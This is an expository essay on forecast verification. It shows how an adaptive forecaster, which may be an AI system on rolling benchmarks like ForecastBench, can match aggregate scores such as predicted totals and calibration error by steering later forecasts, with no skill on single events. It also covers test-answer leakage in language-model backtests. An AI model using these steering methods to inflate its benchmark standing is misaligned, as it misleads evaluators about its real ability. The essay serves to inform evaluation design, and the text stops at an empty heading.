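# Aggregate forecasting scores that an adaptive forecaster can match without skill on single events

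## What a forecasting score is meant to show

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened. Meteorologists, who call it verification, have argued about it the longest. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, already described more than half a century of controversy. Medical researchers evaluate models that estimate a patient's risk of disease, and forecasting platforms evaluate their human users. Researchers have recently begun to evaluate large language models (LLMs) the same way. The result is usually a score, and people tend to read a good score as evidence that the forecaster knew something about the future.

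Some forecasting scores compare a whole period's forecasts with the whole period's outcomes, for example the predicted number of events with the actual number. A good result on such a score may not show skill on single events. An *adaptive forecaster*, whose later forecasts depend on the outcomes or scores it has already seen, can do well by correcting its running errors, without knowing which events will happen. The forecaster may be a person, an AI system or a few lines of arithmetic. How well this method works depends on the score's formula, the timetable and what the organisers publish during the period.

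### Forecasts, outcomes and the Brier score

An *event*, in what follows, is one yes-or-no question about the world, such as whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. Its *outcome* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A probability forecast is a number f between 0 and 1, and the standard penalty for it is the squared distance from the outcome o. The Brier score is the average penalty over N events:

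Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives as the score for an uninformed forecast.

Brier wanted a formula that would give forecasters no reason for "playing the system". He observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. The squared penalty removes this temptation for any single event. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and announces f. The forecaster's expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (f − q)², which is smallest when the forecaster honestly announces q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The property applies to the expected penalty on a single event,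 but not to every other number computed from the same forecasts.

An *aggregate score* is any number computed from the whole set of forecasts and outcomes, such as a total, an average error, or the share of "70%" forecasts that came true. The order of the arithmetic matters. The Brier score squares the difference between each forecast and its own outcome, then averages the squares. A comparison of totals adds up all the forecasts and all the outcomes before taking a single difference, so the result doesn't depend on which forecast belonged to which event.

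### Ten days of rain

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Forecaster A says 30% every morning. Forecaster B looks at the sky.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

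Both forecasters correctly predict a total of three wet days, but only B can tell wet days from dry ones. B therefore has the better Brier score, 0.046 against A's (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21. If B's ten numbers were reassigned so that 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 fell on dry days and the wet days got 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the predicted total would still be exactly right at 3.0, but the Brier score would rise to 0.426, about twice as bad as A's.

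The example is invented, but Brier's own used ten actual rain forecasts from a run in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%. His formula counts the rain and no-rain probabilities separately, so its scores are double those on today's scale, where the figures would be 0.095 and 0.21. He also calculated that forecasting 20% every day, as the climate records might have suggested, would have scored 0.44 on his scale. Changing the constant forecast from 20% to 30% improves the score slightly. Brier thought this credit was deserved because the forecaster had recognised that the period would be wetter than usual, though such a forecaster still cannot distinguish one day from the next. So even a score calculated event by event gives some credit for getting the overall frequency right, which an adaptive forecaster can learn from past results.

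*Per-event skill* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to comparable events that do not, beyond what a stated reference forecast already does. The *reference forecast* is a simple baseline that the forecaster must beat, such as the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) or a market price. The events must be comparable because a forecaster deserves little credit for rating rain likelier in Bergen than in the Sahara. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a widely used guide to these measures, also reserve the word "skill" for improvement over a reference, since some weather is easier to forecast. They add that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score with no real skill. They also warn that a bad forecast can get a perfect mean error (the difference between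 the forecast and observed totals, divided by the number of events) if its errors cancel out.

They also define *resolution* as how much groups of events given different forecasts vary in how often their events happened. A's forecasts have no resolution because all the events are in one group.

### When results become visible

A's and B's errors happened to cancel. An adaptive forecaster can make its errors cancel if it learns how it is doing early enough to adjust its later forecasts. In an evaluation, someone writes a question, the forecaster answers it, the outcome becomes known, the organiser publishes a score, and the forecaster makes its next forecast. *Interim results* are outcomes, partial counts or scores that become visible before the evaluation period ends. The forecaster can receive them at any point between an outcome and a later forecast, even before the organiser publishes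 a score, because anyone can see whether it rained.

The schedule of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, illustrates this. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of conflicts, prices and economic statistics. The timetable below combines the submission rules in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, with the seven-day minimum horizon that Karger and colleagues set out for database questions. The preliminary ranking was added later.

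| Day | Step | What a forecaster can newly see |
|---|---|---|
| 0, start | Organisers release 500 questions | The questions |
| 0, end | Forecasts are due | Nothing |
| 1 | Organisers publish the forecasts | Other teams' forecasts |
| 7 | The shortest database questions fall due | The first outcomes, once the databases update |
| About 10 | A preliminary ranking appears | An early score |
| 14 | Organisers begin publishing resolved forecasts; the next round opens | Results event by event |
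| 50 | The system enters the main leaderboard | An overall score |

A round of 500 forecasts is a *sealed block*, a set of events whose forecasts are all fixed before any of their outcomes can be seen. A team therefore can't use results from some questions to adjust its forecasts on others in the same round. But it may know a good deal about how it did on the first round by the time it answers the second. Karger and colleagues explain that while a market question is still open, ForecastBench scores the forecast against the market's latest crowd estimate and updates the scores nightly. A team can therefore learn which way its forecasts are drifting even before the questions resolve.

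A forecaster is *steering* when it chooses later forecasts to cancel earlier errors in an aggregate, rather than to give its best estimate for each event. Learning from results is legitimate, and a forecaster that discovers it has been too pessimistic about rain should revise its estimates. Suppose that after five days a forecaster has predicted three wet days in total and only one has come. Its honest estimate for each of the next five days is a 40% chance of rain. If it reports 40% each day, its predicted total will rise to 5. If it reports 0% each day, the total will stay at 3. Two of the five days then turn out wet, as the honest estimates implied, which brings the actual count to 3. The steering forecaster matches the total exactly, although it called rain impossible on two days when it rained, and the honest forecaster misses by two. On those five days alone, steering has a Brier score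 of 0.40, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.24. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that an even cruder method, repeating the last outcome, does almost perfectly on a comparison of averages.

### Why AI systems face questions about the future

The opportunity to steer comes partly from a good reform, the move from backtests to rolling benchmarks. A *backtest* tests a forecaster on past events, and the forecaster is supposed to use only what was known at an earlier date. It is quick because the answers already exist. A *live benchmark* uses questions that are still open when the forecasts are made, so the evaluator has to wait for the answers, sometimes for months or years. A *rolling benchmark* is a live benchmark that keeps adding questions, so old ones resolve while new ones are being forecast. ForecastBench is one, and Epoch AI, a research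 organisation, says its system takes in questions and results every night. Many live questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 64 cents, its *prediction-market price* can be read, roughly, as a 64% chance that the event will happen.

AI evaluators moved towards live questions because of *leakage*, in which a forecaster gets information about an outcome that the evaluation assumes it lacks. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways this happens. A search engine restricted to pages from before 2020 still returned results about American politics for "jan 6". A model's stated training cutoff, the date after which it is supposed to know nothing, turned out to be approximate. The choice of questions can also reveal an outcome.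 A forecaster who knows that it is 2025 and that the examiner already has the answer can deduce that Queen Elizabeth did not live to be 100, because she would not have reached that age until 2026.

A little leakage can greatly improve a score under a squared penalty. Suppose a model without leakage would have given 0.6 to an event that happened, for a penalty of 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this as a general rule for forecasts pulled towards the outcome. They also show that the usual check, which compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, and four still showed the pattern that auditors take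 for leakage. Models legitimately know more about the months close to their cutoff, and backtest scores alone cannot separate that knowledge from memorised answers or from skill. Zhang and Stadie would keep backtests but correct them using an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical and treats backtest-based claims that AI has matched top human forecasters as inconclusive.

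A forecaster can't have learned the answers to live questions from its training data. However, results arrive while a live test is still running, whereas a backtest can be answered in one sitting. The differences people now want to measure with live tests are also small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference between several systems and people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that professionals on the Metaculus platform lead the best bots by a margin too small to be significant.

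### Three claims a sponsor may want to make

People who fund or publish an evaluation will want to say that the system forecasts well. That can mean that the totals were right, that readers can take the probabilities at face value, or that the system knows which events will happen. Medical statisticians have long distinguished these meanings, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) name them in *Calibration*.

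A hospital planning next winter's beds may care only about the total number of patients. We can test forecasts for this purpose by comparing the average forecast with the overall rate of events. Van Calster and colleagues call this mean calibration, and Forecaster A passes the test.

A doctor deciding whether to treat one patient needs to know that a stated risk of 20% is accurate. *Calibration* in this fuller sense is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Checking it takes more data, because there must be enough events at each level of probability. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. They also describe two models of heart-disease risk that other researchers tested on two million people in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients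 almost equally well, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, doctors would therefore have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using the first model and 206 using the second.

Trustworthy probabilities also do not imply any knowledge of which events will happen. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated and predicts the correct total of one pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks worse on calibration, since one in five of the "10%" cardinals was elected and none of the "0.5%" ones. The predicted total, 0.975 popes, is also slightly off. The forecaster who knows nothing about the cardinals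 therefore does better on both calibration and totals. The informed forecaster has the better Brier score, but only slightly (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

Both of those numbers look very good beside 0.25, so a claim to know which events will happen has to rest on the gap between the forecaster and a reference forecast. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models about 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes" scored 0.216. The evidence that these models used anything specific to the individual questions is therefore a gap of 0.024 to 0.033, roughly half of what a comparison with 0.25 would suggest. The models were older, so the size of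 the gap is a poor guide to current systems. Even that gap may overstate their skill on single questions. If "yes" is more common in some kinds of question than in others, a forecaster could beat the constant by learning one rate for sport and another for weather, with no idea which team would win.

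## Comparing predicted and actual totals

The easiest aggregate score to match without per-event skill is the gap between the predicted and the actual total. For N events that come one after another, with forecasts f₁, f₂, … and outcomes o₁, o₂, …, it is:

Gap = | Σ f − Σ o |

A gap of 3 means that the forecasts implied three events more, or three fewer, than the number that happened.

### Repeating the last outcome

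Perdomo and Recht work out what a forecaster should do if this gap is all that counts. It should forecast 0 for the first event and after that repeat the previous outcome: 100% if the last event happened, 0% if it didn't. The list of forecasts is then the list of outcomes moved along by one place, so almost everything cancels when we subtract one total from the other:

Σ o − Σ f = (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_N) − (0 + o₁ + … + o_{N−1}) = o_N

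The gap is 1 if the last event happened and 0 if it didn't, however long the period lasts and whatever the events are. On the ten days of rain from the earlier example, the rule works like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
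| Shortfall so far | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

The *shortfall* is the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts so far. Each wet day raises the shortfall to one, and the next day's forecast of 100% brings it back to zero. The forecasts add up to three, which matches the number of wet days. But the forecaster gave a 0% chance of rain on every wet day and a 100% chance on three dry days. Its Brier score is 0.60, nearly three times as bad as the 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%.

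A forecaster's predicted total can match the actual total even when every forecast is completely wrong. This can happen if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, and always chooses the opposite. The forecaster says 0% for the first event, which happens, then 100% for the second, which doesn't, and keeps alternating. After 100 events, its Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but it has predicted 50 events and 50 have happened.

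Fair coins make a less adversarial comparison. An honest forecaster who knows that a coin is fair says 50% before each of 100 flips and gets a Brier score of 0.25, the best anyone can expect. The predicted total is 50 heads, but the actual total has a standard deviation of 5, so the honest forecaster misses it by about 4 on average and comes within one head in only about a quarter of runs. The forecaster that repeats the last flip comes within one head every time, but half of its forecasts are wrong with full confidence, so its Brier score averages 0.50. An evaluator who ranked the two by their totals would nearly always prefer the less informed forecaster.

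Perdomo and Recht note that no forecaster can guarantee a gap smaller than half an event, because the last outcome arrives after the last forecast. Repeating the last outcome is therefore close to the best possible strategy for this measure.

The matched total is also useless for planning, which is usually why people want a total. A hospital planning its winter beds needs to know in autumn how many patients to expect. The forecaster that repeats the last outcome can't provide that number, because it predicts one event at a time as results come in, and its total is complete only when the winter is nearly over.

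### A correction too small to notice

Anyone who looked at a list of forecasts that were all 0% or 100%, half of them wrong, would see that something was amiss. A forecaster can hide the steering by correcting only part of the shortfall each time. Take the fair coin again, and let the forecast be

f = 0.5 + 0.1 × (shortfall so far)

If the coin has produced two more heads than the forecasts implied, the next forecast is 70%. If it has produced one fewer, the next forecast is 40%. The honest forecast is 50% in both cases, because earlier flips don't affect the next one.

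To see how well this works, follow the shortfall from one flip to the next. The new shortfall is the old one plus the outcome minus the forecast, which comes to

new shortfall = 0.9 × (old shortfall) + (o − 0.5)

Each flip adds or subtracts half a head from the accumulated error, as it does for the honest forecaster, but the existing error also shrinks by a tenth. The variance V of the error therefore levels off when V = 0.81V + 0.25, which gives V = 0.25/0.19 ≈ 1.32. The standard deviation is about 1.15 heads, compared with 5 for the honest forecaster after 100 flips.

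The Brier score rises only slightly. The forecast is off by a tenth of the shortfall, and the expected penalty rises by the square of that error. The average squared shortfall is 1.32, so the average increase is 0.01 × 1.32, or about 0.013, and the score settles at about 0.263. Luck alone can move a score by more than 0.013. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events that really have a 70% chance, the Brier score averages 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.018.

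The same calculation works for other strengths of correction.

| Share of the shortfall corrected each time | Standard deviation of the miss after 100 flips | Largest possible miss after 100 flips | Long-run Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 5.0 | 50 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | just under 10 | 0.256 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | just under 5 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | just under 1 | 0.333 |
| 1 (repeat the last flip) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

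The bottom row is the earlier rule, except that its first forecast is 50% instead of 0. A small correction is enough to get most of the improvement in how closely the predicted total matches the actual one. Increasing the correction further causes most of the worsening in the Brier score, so a forecaster trying to score well on both measures will make only small corrections.

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, study this kind of correction in general. They start with any forecaster at all, treat it as a black box, and add an adjustment that they update after each outcome by a fixed fraction of the latest error. The guarantee takes two lines of algebra. The adjustment is simply the sum of all past errors multiplied by that fraction, so, if it started at zero,

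total error so far = current adjustment ÷ fraction

If the adjustment stays within bounds, the total error does too, so the average error shrinks towards zero as the period lengthens. For the coin, the adjustment can never exceed 0.5, so a fraction of 0.1 limits the total error to 5. Both results hold however the outcomes are generated.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran a simulation showing that a forecaster can achieve this without being accurate. They drew random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and predicted each one by the same method, with a fraction of 0.2. The average error shrank towards zero, but the *regret*, meaning the extra loss compared with the best single fixed prediction in hindsight, did not. The predictions kept moving above and below the right value, and these deviations cancelled in the total but not in the squared errors.

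Conversely, they prove that predictions can match the squared error of the best fixed prediction while their average is far from the truth. For example, with probabilities, suppose 50 of 100 events happen, and a forecaster gives those 50 a probability of 100% and the rest 71%. Its Brier score is about 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. It gives every event that happens a higher probability than every event that doesn't, yet it predicts a total of about 85 instead of 50. A comparison of totals would rank this forecaster far below one that repeats the last outcome.

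A longer evaluation does not expose the steering. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the fraction shrinks over time at a suitable rate, average error and average regret can both go to zero. With 10,000 coin flips and a fraction of 0.01, the gap between predicted and actual heads has a standard deviation of about 3.5, compared with 50 for the honest forecaster, and the Brier score rises by only 0.0013.

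A forecaster that knows the true probabilities can also adjust its later forecasts to bring its predicted total closer to the actual one. Suppose each of the first 50 events has a 20% chance and each of the next 50 an 80% chance. Honest forecasts predict a total of ten for the first half. If 13 events happen, the forecaster can make up the difference of three by forecasting 86% instead of 80% for each remaining event. This worsens the expected Brier score on those events by 0.0036.

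Other aggregate scores can also reward steering. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) considers a sequence of events in which the first half are fair coin flips and the second half are certain to happen. Under one measure of calibration, the honest forecaster's expected penalty grows at least in proportion to √N, while a strategic forecaster can keep its expected penalty below a fixed limit. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds a larger gap on a sequence of 20% events followed by 80% events, where the strategic forecaster's penalty becomes exponentially small.

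### When outcomes arrive late

All of these rules need the latest results. Suppose instead that when a forecaster forecasts an event, the newest outcome it can see is from d events earlier. With d = 1 it sees every outcome up to the previous event, as before, and with d = 10 it is missing the nine most recent outcomes.

The blunt rule adapts easily. The forecaster says 50% for the first d events and then repeats the outcome from d events ago. The totals again cancel, except for the 50% forecasts at the beginning and the last d outcomes, which no forecast has repeated:

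Σ o − Σ f = (sum of the last d outcomes) − d/2

On fair coins, the gap between predicted and actual totals has a standard deviation of √d/2 for the steering forecaster, against √N/2 for the honest one. Over 100 flips, the steering forecaster's typical miss is 0.5 heads with immediate results, 1.6 with a delay of 10, and 2.5 with a delay of 25. No rule can do better, because the forecaster makes its last forecast before it sees any of the last d flips and so cannot correct for their randomness. The effect of a delay therefore depends on its size relative to the length of the evaluation. A delay of 25 events halves the advantage of steering in a run of 100 but hardly affects it in a run of 10,000.

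Delay also makes gentle correction harder. A forecaster that adds a tenth of the known shortfall each time, but sees results 20 events late, responds to the same error 20 times before it sees the effect of its first response. It overshoots, then overshoots in the other direction, and the swings grow until the forecasts hit 0% and 100%. To avoid this, it must correct more gently or keep track of the corrections it has already made. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, find that for learning algorithms in general, delay multiplies regret if an opponent chooses the outcomes but only adds to it if the outcomes are random.

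If d equals N, the forecaster sees nothing until the end. This is a sealed block, and the formula gives √N/2, the honest forecaster's own figure. A forecaster may still be lucky with its total, but it has no running error to cancel. (It may have another advantage if part of the count is already public when it makes its forecast, which a sealed block does not prevent.)

A forecaster can steer its predicted total toward the actual one if it forecasts in a series of sealed blocks and learns the results between them. Suppose there are ten rounds of 500 fair coin flips, and the forecaster learns all the results of one round before the next begins. It can take the number of heads by which its total has fallen short so far, divide it by 500, and add the result to each forecast in the new round. After ten rounds, its miss depends only on the luck of the last round and has a standard deviation of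 about 11 heads, compared with about 35 for an honest forecaster that always says 50%. The adjustments are typically about two percentage points per forecast, so they raise the Brier score by only about 0.0005. Large blocks reduce how much a forecaster can gain by steering, but they also make the steering almost impossible to see.

### Separate totals for each category

Requiring the right total in every category, such as politics, sport and economics, makes the comparison only slightly harder if each event belongs to just one category. The forecaster keeps a separate running shortfall for each category and predicts each event by repeating the last outcome from its category. Every category total is then within one event of the truth.

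Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the matching result for gentle corrections. When the groups don't overlap, their method makes an independent correction for each group, which changes only when an event from that group comes up. They tried it on records from a Boston hospital system, using a model they had trained to predict how long patients would stay. Separate corrections by ethnicity and by marital status are guaranteed to remove the average error for every group in the long run. This is useful in a deployed model, which might otherwise underestimate one group's stays for years, but it doesn't show that the model can predict which patients within a group will stay longest.

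They also show that the Elo system, which rates chess players and now language models, is a correction of this kind. After each contest, it adjusts both ratings in proportion to the prediction error. They apply it to Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. Each model's average predicted win rate approaches its actual win rate over time.

Smaller categories reduce the adaptive forecaster's advantage somewhat, because an honest forecaster's errors have fewer events over which to build up. In a category of 20 fair coin flips, the honest forecaster's miss has a standard deviation of 2.2, and correcting each forecast by a tenth of the running miss reduces it to 1.1. In a category of four flips, the same correction reduces it only from 1.0 to 0.87. But totals over four events are also too noisy to be of much use in judging an honest forecaster.

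Overlapping categories are harder to handle, because a forecast that narrows the gap between predicted and actual totals in one category may widen it in another. For example, a question about a French election belongs to both "politics" and "Europe".

### Defensive forecasting

The method that handles overlapping categories handles a great many other checks as well. Its name is *defensive forecasting*, and Perdomo and Recht give an elementary version. It begins by writing every check in the same form, as an average over all events of

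(outcome − forecast) × feature

A *feature* is a number that the forecaster can calculate for an event before the outcome is known. For the overall total the feature is always 1. For the politics total it is 1 on political questions and 0 on the rest. It may also depend on the forecast itself, and this is how calibration tables come in, with a feature that picks out the forecasts near 70%, say. The forecaster then proceeds as follows:

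1. Keep a running sum of (outcome − forecast) × feature for each check.
2. When a new event comes up, multiply each running sum by the new event's value for that feature, and add up the products. Call the result the *lean*. A positive lean means that, on the checks this event affects, past forecasts have been too low on balance.
3. If the lean would be zero or positive at a forecast of 100%, forecast 100%. If it would be zero or negative at a forecast of 0%, forecast 0%.
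4. Otherwise, search for a forecast at which the lean is exactly zero.

Suppose the running sums are −1 for the overall total, +2 for politics and −1 for Europe. If the next question is about an American election, it affects the overall total and politics, so the lean is −1 + 2 = +1 and the forecast is 100%. If it is about European football, the lean is −1 − 1 = −2 and the forecast is 0%. The forecaster needs to know which categories a question belongs to, but doesn't need to know anything about elections or football.

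The search in the last step matters only when a feature depends on the forecast. Suppose there are two checks, the overall total and one that multiplies each error by the forecast. So far the forecaster has given 10% to twenty events and 90% to another twenty, and eleven events in each group happened. The low forecasts fell short by 9 events and the high ones overshot by 7, so the first running sum is 9 − 7 = 2 and the second is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 7 = −5.4. The lean at a forecast f is therefore 2 − 5.4f. It is positive at 0%, negative at 100% and zero at about 37%, so the next forecast is about 37%. When the equation is too complicated to solve directly, the forecaster can check the sign of the lean at the midpoint, keep the half of the interval where the sign changes, and repeat. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a tenth of a percentage point.

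To see why this works, take the overall total alone. When a new outcome arrives, the square of the shortfall changes like this:

(new shortfall)² = (old shortfall)² + 2 × (o − f) × (old shortfall) + (o − f)²

The forecaster can't control the last term, but it is never more than 1. The middle term can be much larger because it grows with the accumulated error, but the forecaster can keep it from being positive. If the old shortfall is positive, a forecast of 100% makes (o − f) either 0 or −1, and if it is negative, a forecast of 0% makes (o − f) either 0 or 1. In both cases the middle term is zero or negative. The square of the shortfall therefore grows by at most 1 per event, so after N events the shortfall is at most √N in either direction.

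With several checks, the sum of the squares of all the running sums replaces the square of the shortfall, and the lean replaces the old shortfall in the middle term. Steps 3 and 4 choose the forecast so that neither outcome can make that term positive. Each check's average over N events is then at most M/√N, where M measures the size of the features. If the only check is the overall total, M is 1 and the limit after 10,000 events is one percentage point.

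This limit is for the worst case and can be loose. For the total over 100 events, it allows a miss of 10, although repeating the last outcome as the next forecast never misses by more than 1. But the limit holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses, and the forecaster needs only one more running sum to add a new check.

Perdomo and Recht point out that, for the quantities the checks cover, anyone who studies the record afterwards can treat each outcome as a random draw with the stated probability, even if the outcomes were not random. This helps to explain why such a record can impress people.

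#### Where the method came from

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, arrived at the method through a betting game. A player called Skeptic tests a forecaster by betting at the odds the forecasts imply. If Skeptic multiplies the starting money many times over, the forecasts were bad. Classical laws of probability translate into betting strategies for Skeptic, each of which makes money if the outcomes break the corresponding law.

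Vovk and colleagues then changed the order of play so that Skeptic has to announce, before each forecast, how the bet will depend on it, and the bet must vary with the forecast without jumps. They proved that the forecaster can now always choose a number at which Skeptic makes no money, whatever happens. The proof is the search described above. The forecaster looks for a forecast at which Skeptic would bet nothing, and if there isn't one, it says 100% or 0%, depending on which way Skeptic is betting. An evaluator who publishes a scoring formula before the forecasts come in is in Skeptic's position.

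They first tried the method on the comparison of totals and were not impressed with the result, writing that "Forecaster fulfils his task too well". If Skeptic bets only against forecasts that are too low, the forecaster says 100% every time. If Skeptic bets against errors in both directions, the forecaster says only 0% or 100% and keeps the predicted total within one event of the actual total.

Defensive forecasts start to look sensible when the method uses a richer set of checks. Vovk and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random bits, using checks that compare forecasts with outcomes at every level of probability. The forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the frequency of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose again after the second, but stalled for a while around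 50%. A defensive forecaster can therefore respond to real changes in the world, and its forecasts are not always easy to distinguish from a statistician's.

Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon (2024), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, extend the approach from yes-or-no events to quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, where a forecaster can match both the average and the variability of the outcomes over a period. They prove that it can satisfy many checks at once with a modest increase in the limit on each error, which is about three times as large with ten checks as with one. Finding the right forecast can be computationally hard for some kinds of check, so in practice they use an approximate search. Their method can also use the forecasts of existing experts, and its score then approaches the best expert's while it still satisfies the checks. This complicates evaluation,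 because a forecaster that passes the checks may have a great deal of skill or none, and a skilled forecaster loses little by adding the bookkeeping needed to pass them.

#### The case for the method

In their tutorial, Perdomo and Recht defend defensive forecasting by arguing that anyone who states clearly how they will judge predictions has already supplied most of the method for making them. Defensive forecasting then "provably optimizes the proposed evaluation", so a person who dislikes the resulting forecasts should reconsider the evaluation. They also point out that ordinary statistical practice is more like this than it seems. Someone who predicts a basketball player's next free throw from the player's past success rate calculates that rate and assumes that the future will resemble the past. The calculation only summarises past results, so any claim to foresight rests entirely on the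 assumption, which no formula applied to those results can confirm.

The corrections remove real errors from models in use. Perdomo and Recht show that when the data come from one stable source, the same algorithms can learn from past examples to predict new ones well. The method can also achieve a Brier score close to that of the best fixed forecast in hindsight. It can't guarantee a low Brier score, because an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast can always make the forecaster wrong.

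When a defensive forecaster's predicted total matches the actual total, the method's guarantee does not support the inference that the forecaster has insight into the events. In Theory of Computing Report's *Calibrated Games* (2026), a post about one of his lectures, Recht says that such a forecaster will do well at fantasy sports, weather and elections without knowing anything about them, as long as the evaluator has set the metrics in advance. His students reacted as if he were doing card tricks, and he thought that was the correct reaction. Perdomo and Recht similarly warn that these algorithms are useful only in comparison with a meaningful baseline.

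An extreme example concerns ranges instead of totals. Suppose an evaluator asks a forecaster each day for a temperature that the day's high has a 90% chance of staying below, and checks only the overall percentage of days on which it does. The forecaster can hit 90% almost exactly, without any temperature data, by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

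## Reporting calibration

Comparing totals lets forecasts that were too high cancel forecasts that were too low. A *calibration table* groups events by forecast and compares forecasts with outcomes within each group, which limits this cancelling. The table shows that the forecaster that repeats the last coin flip is miscalibrated, because only about half of the flips it called certain heads come up heads. With enough flips, the table also shows that the gentler correction is miscalibrated, since a fair coin given a 60% chance of heads still comes up heads half the time.

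The usual one-number summary of the table is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. In each group, take the distance between the forecast and the share of events that happened. Then average these distances, giving each group a weight in proportion to its number of events:

ECE = Σ (events in group ÷ N) × | share that happened − forecast |

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. On fair coins, the forecaster that repeats the last flip has an ECE of about 0.5, and the one that corrects a tenth of its shortfall each time has an ECE of about 0.09 in the long run. Some evaluators group forecasts by exact probability. Others group them into ranges, such as 60% to 70%, and compare the average forecast in each range with the share of events that happened.

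The conclave that Paleka and colleagues imagine, in which one of 100 cardinals becomes pope, produces two very short calibration tables.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Cardinals | Elected | Share elected | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 1% | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Informed | 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.00500 |
| Informed | 0.5% | 95 | 0 | 0% | 0.00475 |

The uninformed forecaster's ECE is exactly 0 and would have been 0 whoever won. The informed forecaster's is 0.00975 and could not have been 0, because the group of five front-runners contains either one future pope or none, so the share elected is 20% or 0% and can't match the 10% forecast. Over many conclaves, the informed forecaster's ECE would approach 0 if one of the front-runners won about half the time, but it would still be no better than the uninformed forecaster's.

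A more informative forecaster can have a worse calibration score even in the long run. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011) gives the example of a sequence that alternates between dry and wet days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated in the long run. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day has an ECE of 0.1, although these forecasts are more useful for planning. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.25.

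Uninformative forecasts do well on ECE because errors can cancel within a group but not between groups. If a forecaster replaces all its forecasts with their average, only one group remains and all the errors in it can cancel, so the ECE may fall but cannot rise. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the same is true of the other calibration measures then in use, whatever the outcomes. For a forecaster that always gives the same probability, ECE is the gap between the predicted and actual totals divided by the number of events, so the calibration table adds nothing to the comparison of totals.

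### Calibration without knowing the base rate

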